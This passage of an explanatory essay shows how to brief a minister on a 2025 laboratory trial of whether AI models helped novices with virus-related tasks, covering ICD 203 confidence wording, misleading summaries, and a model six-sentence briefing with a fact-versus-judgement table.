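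According to the National Intelligence University's review, written in 2019 and released as NIU (2024), the 2007 version of ICD 203 did not define confidence levels. Agencies then used different criteria, and senior readers were confused when likelihood and confidence appeared together. The rule about putting them in separate sentences was a response to this, but NIU reports that the confusion continued within the agencies. The review also argues that the two can't be fully separated, since it makes no sense to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then report low confidence in that judgement.

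For trial results, an adviser could reasonably define confidence more definitely, by how much the probability depends on the prior. Confidence would be low when the probability depends heavily on the prior, as it did after the small invented trial, and higher when it hardly does. The quality of the study would still matter, because a badly run trial can also lead people with different priors to similar probabilities.

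Two other requirements in ICD 203 are useful for any briefing. Analysts must put the main message first and distinguish information from their own assumptions and judgements. Where appropriate, they should also say what new evidence would change their view.

### Two misleading summaries

Suppose a minister has to decide whether to require developers to keep the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The laboratory trial is relevant because its participants used models with such filters switched off. An adviser in a hurry might summarise the trial in either of these ways.

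> AI does not help novices.

> The trial was too small to tell us anything.

The first summary turns a null result into "no effect", particular models from the summer of 2025 into "AI", and a few laboratory tasks into everything a novice might do. In their discussion, Hong and colleagues say that access to the models "did not improve completion" of the core tasks, but they add in the same sentence that the low completion rates limit how informative the result is. An adviser who cut that caveat would end up with something very close to the misleading summary. A minister who believed the summary might conclude that the filters serve no purpose.

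The data count against a gain even half as large as the one forecasters had expected. A minister who believed the second summary would ignore this, and might pay for another trial to answer a question this one had already answered. That summary is tempting because the trial had little power to detect a doubling.

Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, does better than either. It explains that with about 76 people per group and only about 6% succeeding, "one or two lucky participants can swing the result", which most readers could understand without statistical training. However, it reports the success rates only as 5% and 7%. Without the counts, readers can't see that the groups differ by one person, and rounding makes the gap look like 2 percentage points when it is 1.4.

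### A briefing in six sentences

This version is under 200 words long.

> In a laboratory trial in summer 2025, 4 of 77 novices who could use AI models completed three tasks modelled on building a virus, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. The results count against any gain of more than about 7 extra successes per 100 novices, so the models did not get a large share of novices through the tasks. With the models, a novice's small chance of success could still have fallen by three-quarters, stayed the same or risen to more than two and a half times what it was. The participants were mostly undergraduates with eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, and nobody used the more capable models released since. The department judges that this result does not justify removing the filters from current models, and does not by itself justify stricter rules. That advice would change if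 a trial of current models found that they doubled novices' chance of success, or ruled that out.

| Sentence | Basis | Fact or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | The outcome that the researchers had named as primary before the trial | Fact |
| No more than about 7 extra successes per 100 | Upper end of the 95% interval for the difference (−9.9 to 6.9 percentage points) | Calculation; calling more than 7 in 100 "a large share" is a judgement |
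| Chance cut by three-quarters, unchanged or up more than two and a half times | The 95% interval for the risk ratio (0.24 to 2.62) | Calculation |
| People and models | The trial's design and dates | Fact; choosing these limits over others is a judgement |
| Keep the filters, no stricter rules yet | The range of possible effects and the low cost of filters | Judgement |
| What would change the advice | A margin of a doubling | Judgement, and the minister may prefer another margin |

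The briefing starts with the counts because they are the hardest part to misinterpret. "4 of 77" and "5 of 76" show that success was rare, and almost equally rare in both groups. The counts also let readers check the intervals.

The next sentence gives the difference, in extra successes per 100 people, and the one after it gives the ratio, which is how many times the chance of success was multiplied. Giving only one would mislead, because the trial looks reassuring from the difference alone and uninformative from the ratio alone. The briefing gives the difference first because it is easier to picture. Santesso and colleagues likewise tell reviewers to judge the size of an effect in absolute terms, since the same 16% reduction in hip fractures means 3 fewer per 1,000 people at low risk and 32 fewer per 1,000 at high risk.

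The briefing says the results "count against" a large gain, not that they make one "unlikely", because an intelligence official would read "unlikely" as a 20–45% chance, which is far too high here. The briefing also leaves out "significant", the P value and the 95% level, none of which would help the minister decide. Those belong in an annex for the minister's scientific advisers, along with the intervals.

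The sentence on people and models could have mentioned other limits, such as that participants did not have to obtain their own materials and that nobody combined the tasks into one continuous project. The briefing mentions the newer models because that limit is the most likely to make the result out of date, and the participants' background because other potential users may have had scientific training. An adviser who thought access to materials was an attacker's main obstacle could reasonably mention that limit instead.

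The advice on filters is the most open to dispute. It assumes that the filters are cheap and that a doubling is still possible, as in the invented example where a cheap filter was worth buying even for the sceptic. A minister could accept every fact in the briefing and still want to remove the filters, if they thought the filters blocked a lot of useful research, or want stricter rules, if they feared even a small increase in risk.

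### "So does it help or not?"

The minister will probably ask this anyway. An adviser could reply:

> The 2025 models probably helped a little, but nobody can say how much. The researchers estimate about a 4 in 5 chance that the models helped at all with the three main tasks, and less than a 1 in 10 chance that they more than doubled success. These figures are rough because they also draw on the other tasks in the trial.

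"Probably" matches the official meaning in ICD 203, and the numbers beside it follow Budescu's advice. "A little" is a judgement based on the best estimate, which is an increase of about a third. The last sentence explains why confidence is low without using that term. If the minister wants to rely on the 4 in 5 figure, the adviser should also explain what the analysis assumed before the trial.

Answering only "yes" or "no" would be a mistake, because even a rise in success from 6.6% to 6.7% would count as "yes". The adviser can ask how large an increase in success would make the minister change the rules. If the answer is "a doubling", the trial hasn't settled the matter. If it is "an extra 10 people in every 100", the data already count against an effect that large, at least for novices using the 2025 models.

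### When officials have no time for intervals

Some advisers will object that a minister with five minutes for the subject can't be expected to think about confidence intervals, and the experiments partly support them. In the trials by Holst and colleagues, nearly three-quarters of the readers who saw a margin of error misunderstood it, and more time would not necessarily have helped. *Facilitating evidence uptake*, which tested evidence summaries with public-health decision-makers in German-speaking countries, also found that most had trouble with the table of results, even though all of them liked it.

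But several of those decision-makers said they would prefer more pages if these were better organised, and the researchers dropped their four-page limit. They moved the key messages and the relevance for practice to the front page, so officials who had time only for that page could stop there. For each outcome in the tables, they added an example of what the results could mean in a real setting.

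The six-sentence briefing follows the same approach. It gives both ends of the range in ordinary language, without the word "interval" or a pair of numbers in brackets. Leaving out the sentence about the ratio would save the reader a few seconds but make an inconclusive result sound reassuring.

An adviser can sometimes safely leave out the range. In the large invented trial with 104 successes, every ratio in the interval is below the margin of 2, so "The tool does not double success" is enough for a minister who would act only on a doubling. The range matters when its two ends would lead to different decisions, as they do for the laboratory trial.

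If there is room for only one sentence, it should still mention both what the data count against and what they leave open:

> AI models from mid-2025 did not help many more beginners complete these laboratory tasks, but they could still have doubled a small chance of success. The trial did not test newer models.

Nobody has tested this sentence or the longer briefing on ministers, but a department could do a rough check in an afternoon. Before their main trials, Holst and colleagues showed drafts to about ten people and rewrote the parts that confused them. An adviser could give the briefing to a few colleagues who don't know the trial, then ask whether the models could have doubled a beginner's chance of success and whether they could have got an extra 20 beginners in every 100 through the tasks. Anyone who has understood the briefing should answer yes to the first question and no to the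 second.
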